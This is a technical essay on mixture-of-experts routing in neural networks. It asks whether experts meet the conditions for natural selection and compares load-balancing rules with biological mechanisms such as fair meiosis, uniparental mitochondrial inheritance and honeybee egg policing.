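Training on one token helps the other if the two gradients point in similar directions and hurts it if they point in opposite directions. The router's gradient treats the expert's parameters as fixed, so it leaves out this future harm.

Li and colleagues trained a router to take such conflicts into account. Their method rewards grouping gradients that agree, and divides each expert's reward by its load so that an expert cannot score well through size alone. For example, suppose there are three gradients of length 1, where the first two have a dot product of 0.9 and the other two pairs each have a dot product of 0.2. Assigning the first two to one expert and the third to another scores 2.9, while either other pairing scores 2.2.

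Across five mixtures of text-classification tasks, this raised average accuracy by 1.07 percentage points over a router trained on the prediction task alone. In a second set of experiments, balancing losses spread the load more evenly than this method did but hardly changed how far each expert concentrated on one task. Conflicts between tokens can therefore persist even when the load is balanced. These experiments used labelled tasks and gradients averaged over small groups of examples, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary language-model training.

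Capacity limits create a more immediate form of overuse, because each extra token sent to a full expert causes some token to be dropped. Falke and colleagues found that strict limits prevented specialisation, and that the damage from dropped tokens outweighed the benefits of specialisation. Under strict limits, the lowest loss came from strong balancing within small batches, which kept experts from exceeding their capacity.

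Monopoly and overuse can occur together, as in Kiselev's digits network, where the favoured expert has to fit all ten digits through four numbers while the other expert's capacity goes unused. Widening the experts relieves the overuse and removes most of the harm, though the load stays uneven. The evidence fits this combination much better than it fits a cheat, because an early lead can explain which expert gets the tokens and limited capacity explains when this harms the network.

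## Do experts meet the conditions for natural selection?

An early lead and limited capacity can explain a takeover without natural selection. Whether selection is also at work depends on three conditions, which Lewontin (1970) listed in *The Units of Selection*: variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and a correlation between parents and offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin didn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the conditions aren't limited to organisms.

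Competition is not one of the conditions for natural selection. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster becomes a larger share of the total, although neither takes food from the other. The experts' competition for a fixed number of places may be the most Darwinian-looking feature of a mixture-of-experts layer, but it isn't evidence of natural selection.

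Experts differ, and so do their loads, but they don't meet the inheritance condition because they don't reproduce. A layer that starts training with 64 experts ends with the same 64. An expert that doubles its load has more influence on the model's output, but this doesn't create another expert like it. Lewontin applied the same test to molecules on the early Earth. If they did not serve as templates for their own production, they had no reproduction or heredity, so natural selection could not act on them.

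Treating an expert after each training step as the offspring of the same expert before the step would meet the third condition, since the two are nearly identical. But it would remove the differences in reproduction, because every expert, busy or idle, would have exactly one offspring per step. We could instead treat the places in a batch as the population and the expert that fills each place as its type. Types would become more or less common, but a place in the next batch would have no particular parent in the last one, because the router fills it by scoring a new token.

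### Marginal cases and selection by persistence

Biology also has many borderline cases. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts by treating reproduction as the making of a new individual, caused mainly by particular existing individuals of broadly the same kind. This separates reproduction from growth, but not always sharply. Hundreds of aspen trees may share one root system, and biologists disagree about whether a new trunk is an offspring or more of the same plant. The book therefore places populations on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones.

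Experts in the same layer affect one another's loads, so they interact, like the members of clearer Darwinian populations. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of paradigm Darwinian populations, and *Functions and Populations* discusses a definition of a population as individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Experts don't affect one another's chances of either, because they don't reproduce and an expert stays in the model whatever its load.

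Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, revises Lewontin's conditions to drop the requirement of reproduction. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, drops the requirement of a population as well. Arthur gives the example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about $10^{25}$ years to find a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes. The lock improves step by step even though there is only one lock and it leaves no offspring.

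Arthur's conditions are that an entity's features vary randomly, that some of its states last longer than others, and that the variation is slow enough to preserve earlier gains. Neural networks are among Arthur's examples, but the account fits a whole network better than a single expert, because an expert's success doesn't make its state last longer. A dead expert's state lasts longest because it receives no tokens, so its parameters hardly change apart from weight decay, while a busy expert's parameters change at every training step.

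Random variation is also a poor description of training. The choice of batch is random, but gradient descent calculates which change would lower the loss before making it. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) doesn't require variation to be random, but says that selection may explain less of the result when it isn't.

### Separating re-routing from learning

The Price equation, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, splits a change in a population's average into two parts. Let $q_i$ be the quality of expert $i$, $p_i$ its share of the tokens before some stretch of training and $p_i'$ its share afterwards. Its relative fitness is $w_i = p_i'/p_i$, and the average quality $\bar q$ weights each expert by its share. Then

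$$\Delta\bar q = \mathrm{Cov}(w,q) + \mathrm{E}_w(\Delta q) = \sum_i (p_i'-p_i)\,q_i + \sum_i p_i'\,\Delta q_i.$$

The first term, the covariance between fitness and quality, is positive when share moves towards the better experts. The second term is the average change in the experts themselves, weighted by their new shares.

| Expert | Share | Quality | Gain from re-routing | Gain from learning |
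|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 1.0 → 1.1 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.8 → 0.85 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Both | | 0.90 → 1.00 (average) | +0.02 | +0.08 |

Average quality rises by 0.10, of which 0.02 comes from the shift in shares and 0.08 from learning. If the contribution from the shift in shares stayed near zero while the layer improved, that would be evidence against selection, because moving tokens to better experts could not be the main cause of the improvement.

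A positive first term doesn't prove natural selection, because the equation holds for any two sets of shares and qualities, including those of two shops that gain and lose customers. The equation also doesn't identify what caused the shares to shift. The first term would still be 0.02 if a designer had shifted them by hand. The split between re-routing and learning also depends on a convention. If we value the shift in shares at the new qualities instead of the old ones, re-routing contributes 0.025 and learning 0.075.

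Quality is even harder to measure, because an expert's average improves when it stops receiving its most difficult tokens, even if its parameters haven't changed. Re-routing would then appear as learning in the equation. To avoid this, researchers would have to test every expert on the same tokens before and after, including tokens it doesn't normally process.

### When designers copy or remove experts

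Experts don't reproduce by themselves in an ordinary training run, but designers sometimes copy them. Their copying methods differ in what the copies inherit and in whether load determines the outcome.

| Practice | Do copies inherit differences between experts? | Does load decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting all experts from one trained block | No, they share one parent | No |
| Copying some experts more than others during training | Yes | In some methods |
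| Pruning little-used experts | There are no copies | Yes |
| Resetting dead experts | Only if a working expert is the template | Yes, for which expert to replace |
| Duplicating busy experts when serving a model | Yes, exactly | Yes |

In sparse upcycling, a layer's experts all start as identical copies of the trained block they replace. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, applied it to trained dense models for text and images, typically turning half of the feed-forward blocks into sparse layers. Only the router began with random weights. A sparse language model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's original computation to catch up with the upcycled one. According to *OLMoE*, Qwen2, MiniCPM and reportedly Mixtral were also upcycled. OLMoE was not, partly because upcycling ties the new model to some of the old one's design choices.

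The copies inherit a great deal, but they start out identical, and no router has yet selected among them. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) points out that if the gate weights sum to one, the layer's output is the same whichever experts the router picks. Each selected expert's output then equals the layer's, so the prediction task at first doesn't favor routing to any one of them.

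The copies can diverge once they receive different tokens, though perhaps not by much. *DeRS* (2025) reports that trained experts remained extremely similar to the block they were copied from. *Marco-MoE* (2026) argues that identical copies struggle to specialise. It therefore uses a method from *Drop-Upcycling* (2025), which replaces the weights of a fraction of each expert's internal units with random numbers that have a matching mean and spread, and keeps the inherited weights elsewhere. This resembles mutation, but it doesn't make some experts leave more copies than others.

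### Copying some experts more than others

Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Upcycling*, came closer to selective breeding. They trained a model with 32 experts per sparse layer on 380 billion tokens, then expanded each layer to 64 experts and continued training. They kept all the original experts and made the most copies of those with the largest squared gradients. Each copy inherited its parent's parameters and router vector, with a little noise added to its routing bias. Bias balancing then ensured that every copy received tokens, which helped the copies diverge from their parents.

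After training on another 190 billion tokens, the expanded model had a validation loss of 1.305, compared with 1.308 for a model that had 64 experts from the start. The expanded model used about a third less computing time, but its average benchmark score was slightly lower, at 52.1 against 53.4.

Dwivedi and colleagues tested whether the choice of parents matters by comparing several rules for choosing them in a smaller model. The table shows validation loss after different amounts of further training, each given as a percentage of the original training.

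| Further training | 32 experts throughout | New experts random | One copy of each | More copies of high-gradient experts | 64 experts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.857 | 3.107 | 2.853 | 2.844 | 2.808 |
| 50% | 2.835 | 3.010 | 2.809 | 2.804 | 2.785 |
| 100% | 2.809 | 2.963 | 2.769 | 2.759 | 2.758 |

Inheritance made a large difference, since adding random new experts left the model worse off than adding none. Choosing which experts to copy made a smaller difference, but it helped at every budget. Adding variation did not help much. None of the 20 methods tried for making the copies or their routing more diverse lowered the final loss by more than 0.001 compared with plain copying. This doesn't contradict *Marco-MoE*, which started from a single dense block, whereas these copies came from experts that already differed.

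In a single round of this procedure, the experts vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their parents. This meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, except that there is no evidence that the copies inherit their parents' success. The procedure selects experts by the size of their gradients rather than by their success in routing. A higher load probably helps an expert get copied, because its gradient sums contributions from more tokens, but an expert can also have a large gradient because it handles its tokens badly.

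In another method, load does determine which experts become parents, meaning which ones are copied. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into copies of experts so that designers can later delete those copies. The method counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text, subtracts how often it picks that expert on ordinary text, and copies the experts with the largest differences. It also scales down the originals, because they would otherwise compete with their copies for the hazardous tokens.

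Designers can also test new experts after adding them. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) describes a method that adds experts during the first tenth of training. It temporarily disables a recently added expert and removes it permanently if the loss doesn't rise. An expert's survival depends on its contribution to the whole model, so even a heavily used expert would be removed if the others could do its work.

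### Pruning and resetting

Pruning removes experts from a trained model to save memory. The simplest rule keeps the experts with the highest load. Many experts look expendable because they are rarely used. *PRIME* (2026) found that 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were almost never used in its sample, and *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that use remains very uneven despite load-balancing losses.

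Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compared this rule with one that scores an expert by its average contribution on the tokens it processes:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{x\in B_i} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

where $B_i$ is the set of those tokens, $g_i(x)$ is the gate weight and $\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$ is the length of the expert's output vector. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the direct advantage of a high load. The table gives average coding scores, in per cent, after the researchers removed half of the experts without retraining.

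| Model | Intact | Kept by load | Kept by average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 30.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 63.1 | 5.6 | 62.4 |

Removing the quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts with the lowest load lowered its score by only half a point, which fits *PRIME*'s figure for unused experts. When more experts are removed, load is a poor guide to which ones the model needs. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that the contribution score does better because it helps keep experts that the router rarely picks but that contribute a lot when picked. The result also depends on the text used to choose the experts. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero.

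Pruning experts, even when they are chosen well, is only part of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another and none reproduce. The proportions change, but Godfrey-Smith regards such culling as insufficient for natural selection on its own. Arthur makes a related point about beads falling through a stack of increasingly fine sieves. The smallest beads reach the bottom, but the finest sieve alone would have produced the same result, and no sieve creates a new kind of bead. Pruning similarly sorts experts that training has already produced.

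Overwriting dead experts during training could add the reproduction that an ordinary run lacks. If the new parameters are random, the new expert has no parent to inherit from. If they are copied from a busy expert, routing determines both which expert disappears and which one is copied. Repeating this throughout training, with copies that go on to diverge, would be a much better candidate for natural selection than anything in an ordinary run. It is still unclear whether overwriting counts as reproduction or as the transformation of an existing expert. Godfrey-Smith raises the same question about prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins fold the same way, and considers them a very dubious case.

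Dead experts may recover without a reset. *E = T*H/(O+B)* (2026) reports that the number of dead experts in an image classifier rose from 4 to 12 during the first 10 passes through the data, then fell back to 4 by the 80th. The paper attributes the recovery to a balancing loss that pushed the router to try inactive experts again. The counts are hard to interpret because the paper also lists 12 of 16 experts as active when 12 were dead. In any case, an expert that recovers this way is the same individual with more tokens, so its recovery does not count as a birth.

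### Duplicates in deployed models

Companies that serve large models often duplicate busy experts so that the chips holding them don't delay the rest. In one layer that *CRAFT* (2026) examined, two experts handled about 20% of the load. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a common procedure for duplicating experts, which spreads groups of experts across machines, replicates the popular ones and assigns the replicas to chips.

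An expert's load determines whether it is copied. The system in *vExpert* (2026) replicates the experts that the router has picked most often. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes spare slots whose expert copies change as the load shifts. The copies in *ISER-MoE* (2026) last for only one use of a layer, and in replays of recorded traffic they removed 98–99% of the excess load.

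Copying in these systems has no effect on the competition between experts, even though the systems seem to offer everything that an ordinary training run lacks: experts differ, the successful ones get more copies, and the copies are exact. If an expert that handles 10% of the tokens gets a duplicate, each copy handles about 5%, and the router picks that expert exactly as often as before. The advantage also does not compound. In a biological population, a type with twice as many members leaves about twice as many offspring, other things equal. Here the number of copies in the next round depends on the expert's total load, not on how many copies it already has. The parameters also stay fixed, so no new variants arise.

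### The case for calling experts units of selection

Biological definitions of natural selection do not require entities to copy themselves. Retroviruses evolve, although infected cells build the new virus particles. Engineers can also choose which experts to copy, because Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important divide between natural and artificial selection. By these standards, the experts that Dwivedi and colleagues copied were units of selection for at least one round.

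On some accounts, an ordinary training run would count as natural selection. *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* (2022) argues that heritability need not be part of the definition of a unit of selection. The router accepts or rejects an expert as a whole, and the more useful experts tend to gain influence over time. An expert also keeps most of its parameters from one step to the next, so an improvement at one step can affect its later success. If an aspen grove can be evolutionarily successful by spreading over more ground, an expert might be successful by processing more kinds of token.

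This view also has some practical value because it draws attention to differences among experts that layer-wide averages hide, and it makes the re-routing term in the Price equation worth measuring. The replicator equation describes changes in share even when nothing literally reproduces, although softmax gradient descent follows a different equation.

### The case against

An expert with a higher load has more influence, but it doesn't reproduce more. Its load is like the light a tree collects by outgrowing its neighbours, while the tree's share of the next generation depends on its seeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a broader kind of unit, the interactor, which interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole. An expert fits that part of the definition, but the interaction must also cause some things to replicate more than others,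 and nothing replicates in an ordinary training run.

Experts wouldn't meet the conditions even if reproduction weren't required, because those that win tokens don't persist any better than those that lose them. Most of their abilities also come from gradient descent rather than selection among variants. Gradient descent computes an improvement for each expert directly, and would do so even if every expert's share of tokens stayed constant. In the worked example, average quality would still have risen by 0.075 with constant shares.

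The case against calling experts units of selection is stronger for ordinary training, where it requires defining "reproduction" or "persistence" so broadly that the term no longer distinguishes success from failure. Selective copying comes closer to natural selection, but one round is only part of an evolutionary process. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest doubling the number of experts several times, which would create lineages. Researchers could then check whether the descendants of much-copied experts are also copied more. The published experiments cover only one doubling.

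## Which balancing rules resemble fair inheritance and fixed quotas?

A balancing rule can resemble the ways organisms limit conflict among their parts even if experts don't reproduce. Some biological arrangements fix each part's share, or its chance of a share, before any part has gained an advantage. The most similar routing rules likewise limit an expert's load regardless of what the expert learns.

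### Fair meiosis and the genes that evade it

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm (together called gametes), puts one of the two copies into each gamete. The copies may be different versions of the gene, and each version normally has an even chance of ending up in a given gamete.

A segregation distorter is a version of a gene or block of genes that ends up in more than half of its carrier's successful gametes. It is one kind of selfish genetic element, a stretch of DNA that improves its own chances of being passed on, often at its carrier's expense. A well-studied example is the t haplotype, a block of genes on mouse chromosome 17. In laboratory crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, fathers with one t chromosome passed it to 89.7% of 175 offspring when the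 mothers had none. Mothers with one t chromosome passed it to 51.8% of 203 offspring, which fits an even chance. *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2* reports that some fathers pass it to as many as 99% of their offspring.

These fathers still make equal numbers of the two kinds of sperm. As *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains, the bias comes from a poison and an antidote that together impair the tails of only the sperm that lack the t haplotype. Four stretches of reversed DNA keep the haplotype from breaking up between generations. Fruit flies have a similar system, Segregation Distorter, which males pass to most or all of their offspring. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) links its sperm-killing to small RNA molecules, but the full mechanism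 is still unknown.

Okasha (2012), in *Social Justice, Genomic Justice and the Veil of Ignorance*, gives an example of a distorter that spreads while harming its carriers. An organism with two ordinary copies of a gene leaves 10 successful gametes, one with a single distorter leaves 9, and one with two distorters leaves 8. Six of the 9 gametes carry the distorter. While the distorter is rare, almost all its copies are in organisms with only one, so each copy leaves 6 descendants, compared with about 5 for an ordinary copy. Under fair meiosis, each distorter copy would leave only 4.5, and the distorter would die out.

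Okasha writes that the two versions eventually settle into a stable mixture, but with these numbers the distorter would take over completely. With random mating, a distorter copy leaves one more descendant than an ordinary copy however common it becomes, so eventually every organism leaves 8 gametes instead of 10. Real distorters are often much rarer. About 10% of wild house mice carry the t haplotype, and *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* reports that the fly system's frequency is below 10% in each population. Most t haplotypes carry mutations that are lethal when inherited from both parents, and other genes can suppress distorters.

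### An equal chance as a veil of ignorance

Okasha compares fair meiosis to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used to study justice. In it, someone chooses how to organise society without knowing which member they will be, so they cannot favour themselves. Harsanyi argued that such a person would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

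Fair meiosis has a similar effect on genes. If a mixed organism leaves $G$ successful gametes, the expected number that carry either version is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{copies}] = \frac{G}{2}.$$

With two gametes, a version of a gene has a one-in-four chance of being in both, one-in-two of being in only one and one-in-four of being in neither, for an average of one copy. A version can increase its expected number of copies only by increasing $G$, the number of gametes, which helps the rival version equally. Natural selection then favours versions that help the whole organism.

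Okasha points out that each version's expected number would still be $G/2$ if a single coin toss decided all of an organism's gametes at once, instead of a separate draw for each. Okasha doesn't know why evolution settled on separate draws. In routing, the choice between repeated draws and a single one makes a large difference.

### Random and hash routing

A layer can pick experts at random every time a token arrives, which is like tossing a coin each time. Hash routing is like a single toss made before training begins. In both cases, nothing an expert computes can increase its share of tokens.

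*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) tested hashing on Reddit discussions, in a model with one sparse layer of 64 experts and one expert per token. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) tested random routing in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with eight experts in every layer, two experts per token and no balancing loss. The table gives perplexity, which is comparable only within a column.

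| Routing rule | Reddit model | GPT-2-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network, no experts | 24.90 | 33.6 |
| Trained router, no balancing loss | 24.80 | 26.7 |
| Trained router, best balancing loss | 23.65 | not tested |
| Random hash of the token | 23.22 | not tested |
| Hash of the token's position | 25.07 | not tested |
| New random draw every time | not tested | 34.6 |
| Random router that never trains | not tested | 27.0 |

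When each token's expert was redrawn at random every time, every expert received the same mixture of text, and the model did slightly worse than a dense network despite having far more parameters. Random hashing gave each expert a consistent set of tokens and did better than a trained router with its best balancing loss. Hashing by position in the text was equally consistent but did no better than a dense network, so the fixed rule also has to group tokens by something that matters for prediction.

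An experiment on a much larger model suggests the same. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER-MoE*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Flash on operations research problems, assigning experts in rotation by token position. Training steps took 27% less time than with the usual router, but scores on four tests were 0.6 to 4.2 points lower. They attribute the loss to experts becoming more alike. The rotation also overrode assignments that the experts had already learned, which could have lowered the scores without making the experts more alike.

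A trained router sometimes beats hashing. Using five sparse layers of 16 experts, Roller and colleagues measured a perplexity of 23.00 with a trained router and 23.21 with hashing. They also found that the trained router did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 entries. They suggest that learned choices matter more when there are few experts, because with more experts many different assignments can work.

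A random hash gives every expert the same chance of being assigned a given token, but common words still make the loads uneven. Roller and colleagues evened them out somewhat by assigning the most common tokens first, each to the expert with the smallest load so far. Perplexity hardly changed, at 23.16. Hashing loses the ability to route by context.

Hashing also doesn't send more tokens to an expert that improves the model's predictions, whereas under fair meiosis a gene that helps its carrier leave more offspring still spreads, because $G$ grows.

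Experts still compete under a random router that never trains, even though it resembles another lottery. Its router vectors are fixed, but earlier layers can learn to change the token vectors, and so change which experts win. In Mohamud and colleagues' model, the busiest expert received 44.9% of routed tokens on average with this router and 45.3% with a trained one. The t haplotype gets around fair meiosis in a comparable way, by acting on sperm after an even division.

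### One copy per cell cycle

Before dividing, a cell normally copies all its DNA exactly once. Copying starts at many points called origins, and *Preventing DNA over-replication* describes the licensing system that controls them. Certain proteins must assemble at an origin before copying can start there. Once copying has begun, they can't assemble there again until the cell has gone through mitosis, which separates the two sets of DNA. This prevents any stretch of DNA from outnumbering the rest by being copied several times in one cycle.

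This control sometimes fails, and parts of the DNA are then copied more than once. Extra copies of genes are common in cancer cells, but *Control of Eukaryotic DNA Replication Initiation* leaves open whether excess copying is a major cause of cancer.

Balanced assignment fills every expert's quota exactly, much as a cell must copy every stretch of DNA exactly once. Capacity limits are a looser match because they set a maximum number of tokens per expert but no minimum.

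Licensing doesn't depend on how useful a gene is, but under a capacity limit the router's scores still determine which experts fill up, and they can also determine which tokens a full expert keeps. Li and colleagues developed a rule of this kind because 10% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's experts received more than 88% of the load on specialised text. An overloaded expert keeps the tokens whose vectors are closest in direction to its router vector and drops the rest.

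They compared the cap with ordinary fine-tuning on three models and three kinds of task. With the cap, training was 1.13 to 1.94 times as fast and the model scored higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the cap did not consistently reduce quality. They also tried sending the excess tokens to similar experts with spare room. They describe this as worse than dropping the tokens because it disturbs the other experts' specialisation, but it scored lower in only five of the nine comparisons. The results therefore don't settle whether underused experts should receive the excess.

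Fixed quotas also prevent useful exceptions. Cells in a fruit fly's developing eggshell need many copies of certain genes, and *Physiological re-replication during human stem cell differentiation* describes how they bypass the usual limit to make them. A capacity limit rules out such exceptions by stopping an expert from taking more tokens even when they would improve the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues found that some busy experts seem to receive too few tokens, which suggests that this can be a real problem.

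### Mitochondria from one parent

Each cell contains many mitochondria, which supply most of its energy and have their own DNA. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* describes a possible conflict in which a mutation makes mitochondrial DNA multiply faster but produce less energy. Such a mutation can spread inside a cell while harming it. If offspring inherited mitochondria from both parents, the faster type from one parent could also displace the mitochondria from the other.

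In most species, nearly all mitochondria come from one parent, usually the mother. This stops the two parents' mitochondria from competing, but it does so by excluding one parent's, regardless of which work better, rather than by giving both equal chances. Useful mutations in the father's mitochondria are therefore usually lost.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that this rule restrains selfish DNA. *Deletion of the sex-determining gene SXI1α enhances the spread of mitochondrial introns* describes an experiment on a fungus that normally inherits mitochondria from one parent. When researchers removed a gene that enforces the rule, selfish segments of mitochondrial DNA spread more easily. This doesn't establish why the rule evolved, and biologists have proposed other reasons, including easier removal of harmful mutations. The rule also isn't absolute. *Modes and mechanisms for the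 inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* notes increasingly common reports of fathers' mitochondria reaching offspring in animals.

Preventing competition within cells still leaves selection between family lines, and can make that selection work better. *Uniparental Inheritance Promotes Adaptive Evolution in Cytoplasmic Genomes* (Christie and Beekman, 2016) used a computer model to compare inheritance from one parent with inheritance from both. With one parent, different beneficial mutations interfered less with each other, and selection removed harmful ones more effectively.

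A routing rule can similarly prevent competition by reserving experts for certain inputs. Falke and colleagues' reference router reserved experts for particular languages. An expert reserved for one language could not receive tokens that clearly matched another, however good it became at processing them. The rule improved predictions only when it left ambiguous tokens to learned routing.

### Starting from a single cell

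Most animals begin life as one cell, so all their cells start with the same genes. *Multicellularity in animals* explains how this shifts selection from cells to whole organisms. If a mutant cell that doesn't cooperate founds a new body, all the cells in that body inherit the mutation. The mutant has no cooperative neighbours to exploit, and its body does worse than others.

The cells accumulate mutations as they divide, and some of these mutations cause cancers, as *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes. But a cancer normally dies with the body, and the next generation starts again from a single cell.

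Sparse upcycling gives experts a similar start, since they begin as identical copies. With a softmax over only the selected experts, training on the prediction task does not at first raise any copy's score above the others. With a softmax over all the experts, the selected experts' scores can immediately rise relative to those of the unselected experts, even while all are identical.

Suppose two experts both output 1, their gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the correct output is 3. As before, the loss is half the squared error. The first step changes the experts' outputs but not their scores. If the outputs can move freely and the learning rate is 0.1, expert 1 moves to 1.15 and expert 2 to 1.05, because expert 1 has the larger gate weight. At the second step, the gradient for expert 1's score is −0.03, so its score rises. Starting with identical experts therefore delays the competition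 by only one step, and the router's random initialization determines which expert gets ahead.

Duplicated parts of a network never diverge if they receive the same gradients. *SPARKLING* (2026), a paper on widening neural networks during training, calls this a "symmetry lock". Routing usually breaks this symmetry by giving copied experts different tokens or gate weights. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes a 76-billion-parameter model in which random routing and variation in the data gradually make the experts different.

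The delay can slow training. *Drop-Upcycling* compared several ways to initialise eight-expert models and trained most of the models on 500 billion tokens. Exact copies started ahead of experts with random parameters but then learned more slowly. Experts with partly randomised weights kept the early advantage and learned about as fast as those trained from scratch. However, making the experts different can erase some of what they inherited. *SPRI* (2026) studied upcycling with limited data and found that all the earlier methods it tested did worse than fine-tuning the original dense model.

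Starting out identical is more useful for cells in a body than for experts, because cells with the same genes can do different work. A nerve cell and a liver cell differ mainly in which genes they use. An expert's parameters determine what it computes, so experts with the same parameters are redundant until training makes them different.

### What rewards a useful expert when loads are equal?

Fair meiosis gives an organism's two copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, but selection still acts among organisms. A gene that raises its carrier's output from 10 gametes to 12 raises its own expected number of copies from 5 to 6. An expert under equal loads cannot gain in this way, because its share of the token assignments is fixed and the total number in a batch stays the same however well the model predicts.

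Requiring equal loads is stricter than fair meiosis, because versions of a gene with equal chances of transmission can still become common or rare in the population. A closer biological equivalent would be a rule that always kept every version of a gene equally common, even when natural selection would otherwise favor one of them.

Experts can still improve because gradient descent changes their parameters. The loss depends on the whole network's output, much as selection among organisms depends on how the whole organism performs. But gradient descent adjusts each expert in place instead of replacing weak experts with better ones, and under hashing an expert that learns slowly keeps all its tokens.

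Learned routing with a balancing loss or bias leaves more room to assign tokens by merit. These rules limit how many tokens an expert receives, but the router still influences which ones. An expert can gain tokens it handles well and lose others while its total load stays the same. The comparison between experts is still incomplete because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, neither the prediction loss nor load balancing evaluates the experts that a token did not use.

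When designers compare complete models and reuse the designs that work, the process is closer to selection among organisms. Both models in *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, keep the previous generation's learned routing with bias balancing in all but their first three layers. But designers usually pass on the routing rule rather than the trained experts. A benchmark score for the whole model is a poor measure of any one expert, so a weak expert among thousands can easily go unnoticed.

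## Which balancing rules resemble policing, and where does the likeness fail?

Fair meiosis and fixed quotas limit a part before it gains any advantage. Organisms and colonies also have defences that act once a part has begun to take more than its share. Balancing losses and bias balancing act at this later stage too, since both respond to the load an expert already has.

Published work on mixture-of-experts models doesn't appear to compare balancing with biological policing. *E = T*H/(O+B)* comes closest, describing a layer's experts as an ecology that can stay healthy or collapse. Xu and colleagues relate router training to the replicator equation, but this concerns how takeovers happen, not the remedies. The comparison with policing is therefore an interpretation, not an established result.

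### Egg removal in honeybee colonies

Worker honeybees can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used variants of an enzyme to tell workers' eggs from the queen's in four colonies. Workers had laid about 2.75% of the male eggs in combs left in the hive for two hours, but only 0.29% in combs left for 16 hours.

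To measure how fast the eggs disappeared, Visscher placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies. The bees removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute, so the fraction left after $t$ minutes was roughly $e^{-0.026t}$, and half were gone within 27 minutes. After correcting for these removals, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays them, or three or four bees in a colony of this size. Removal must slow later, because at a constant rate almost no eggs would survive the three days to hatching, yet about one in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son.

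Workers also destroy some of the queen's eggs by mistake. Earlier experiments, in which researchers moved the queen's eggs with forceps, suggested that workers removed about half of them. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* found that when nobody handled the eggs, workers removed only 9.6% of them from the cells for males and 4.1% from the cells for workers over two days, and the queen replaced most of those.

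This behaviour can evolve because it benefits the genes of the workers that do it. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) gives a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons as 1/2 and to other workers' sons as

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. With one mate the second figure is 0.75, so a worker passes on more of her genes through her sisters' sons than through the queen's. With ten mates it is 0.30, and removing her sisters' eggs pays. Honeybee queens mate many times. Relatedness may not be the whole explanation, because *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* points out that worker reproduction can also cost the colony. According to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of that study, policing also serves to make the colony more efficient.

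Honeybee workers judge an egg by who laid it, and their policing protects the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction, which is nothing like a balanced load. A routing rule modelled on honeybees would take tokens away from minor experts and send them to the dominant one.

### Suppressor genes

In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes" that acts against selfish genes. A selfish gene that harms its carrier also harms most of the carrier's other genes, which are so numerous that one is likely to mutate into a suppressor of it.

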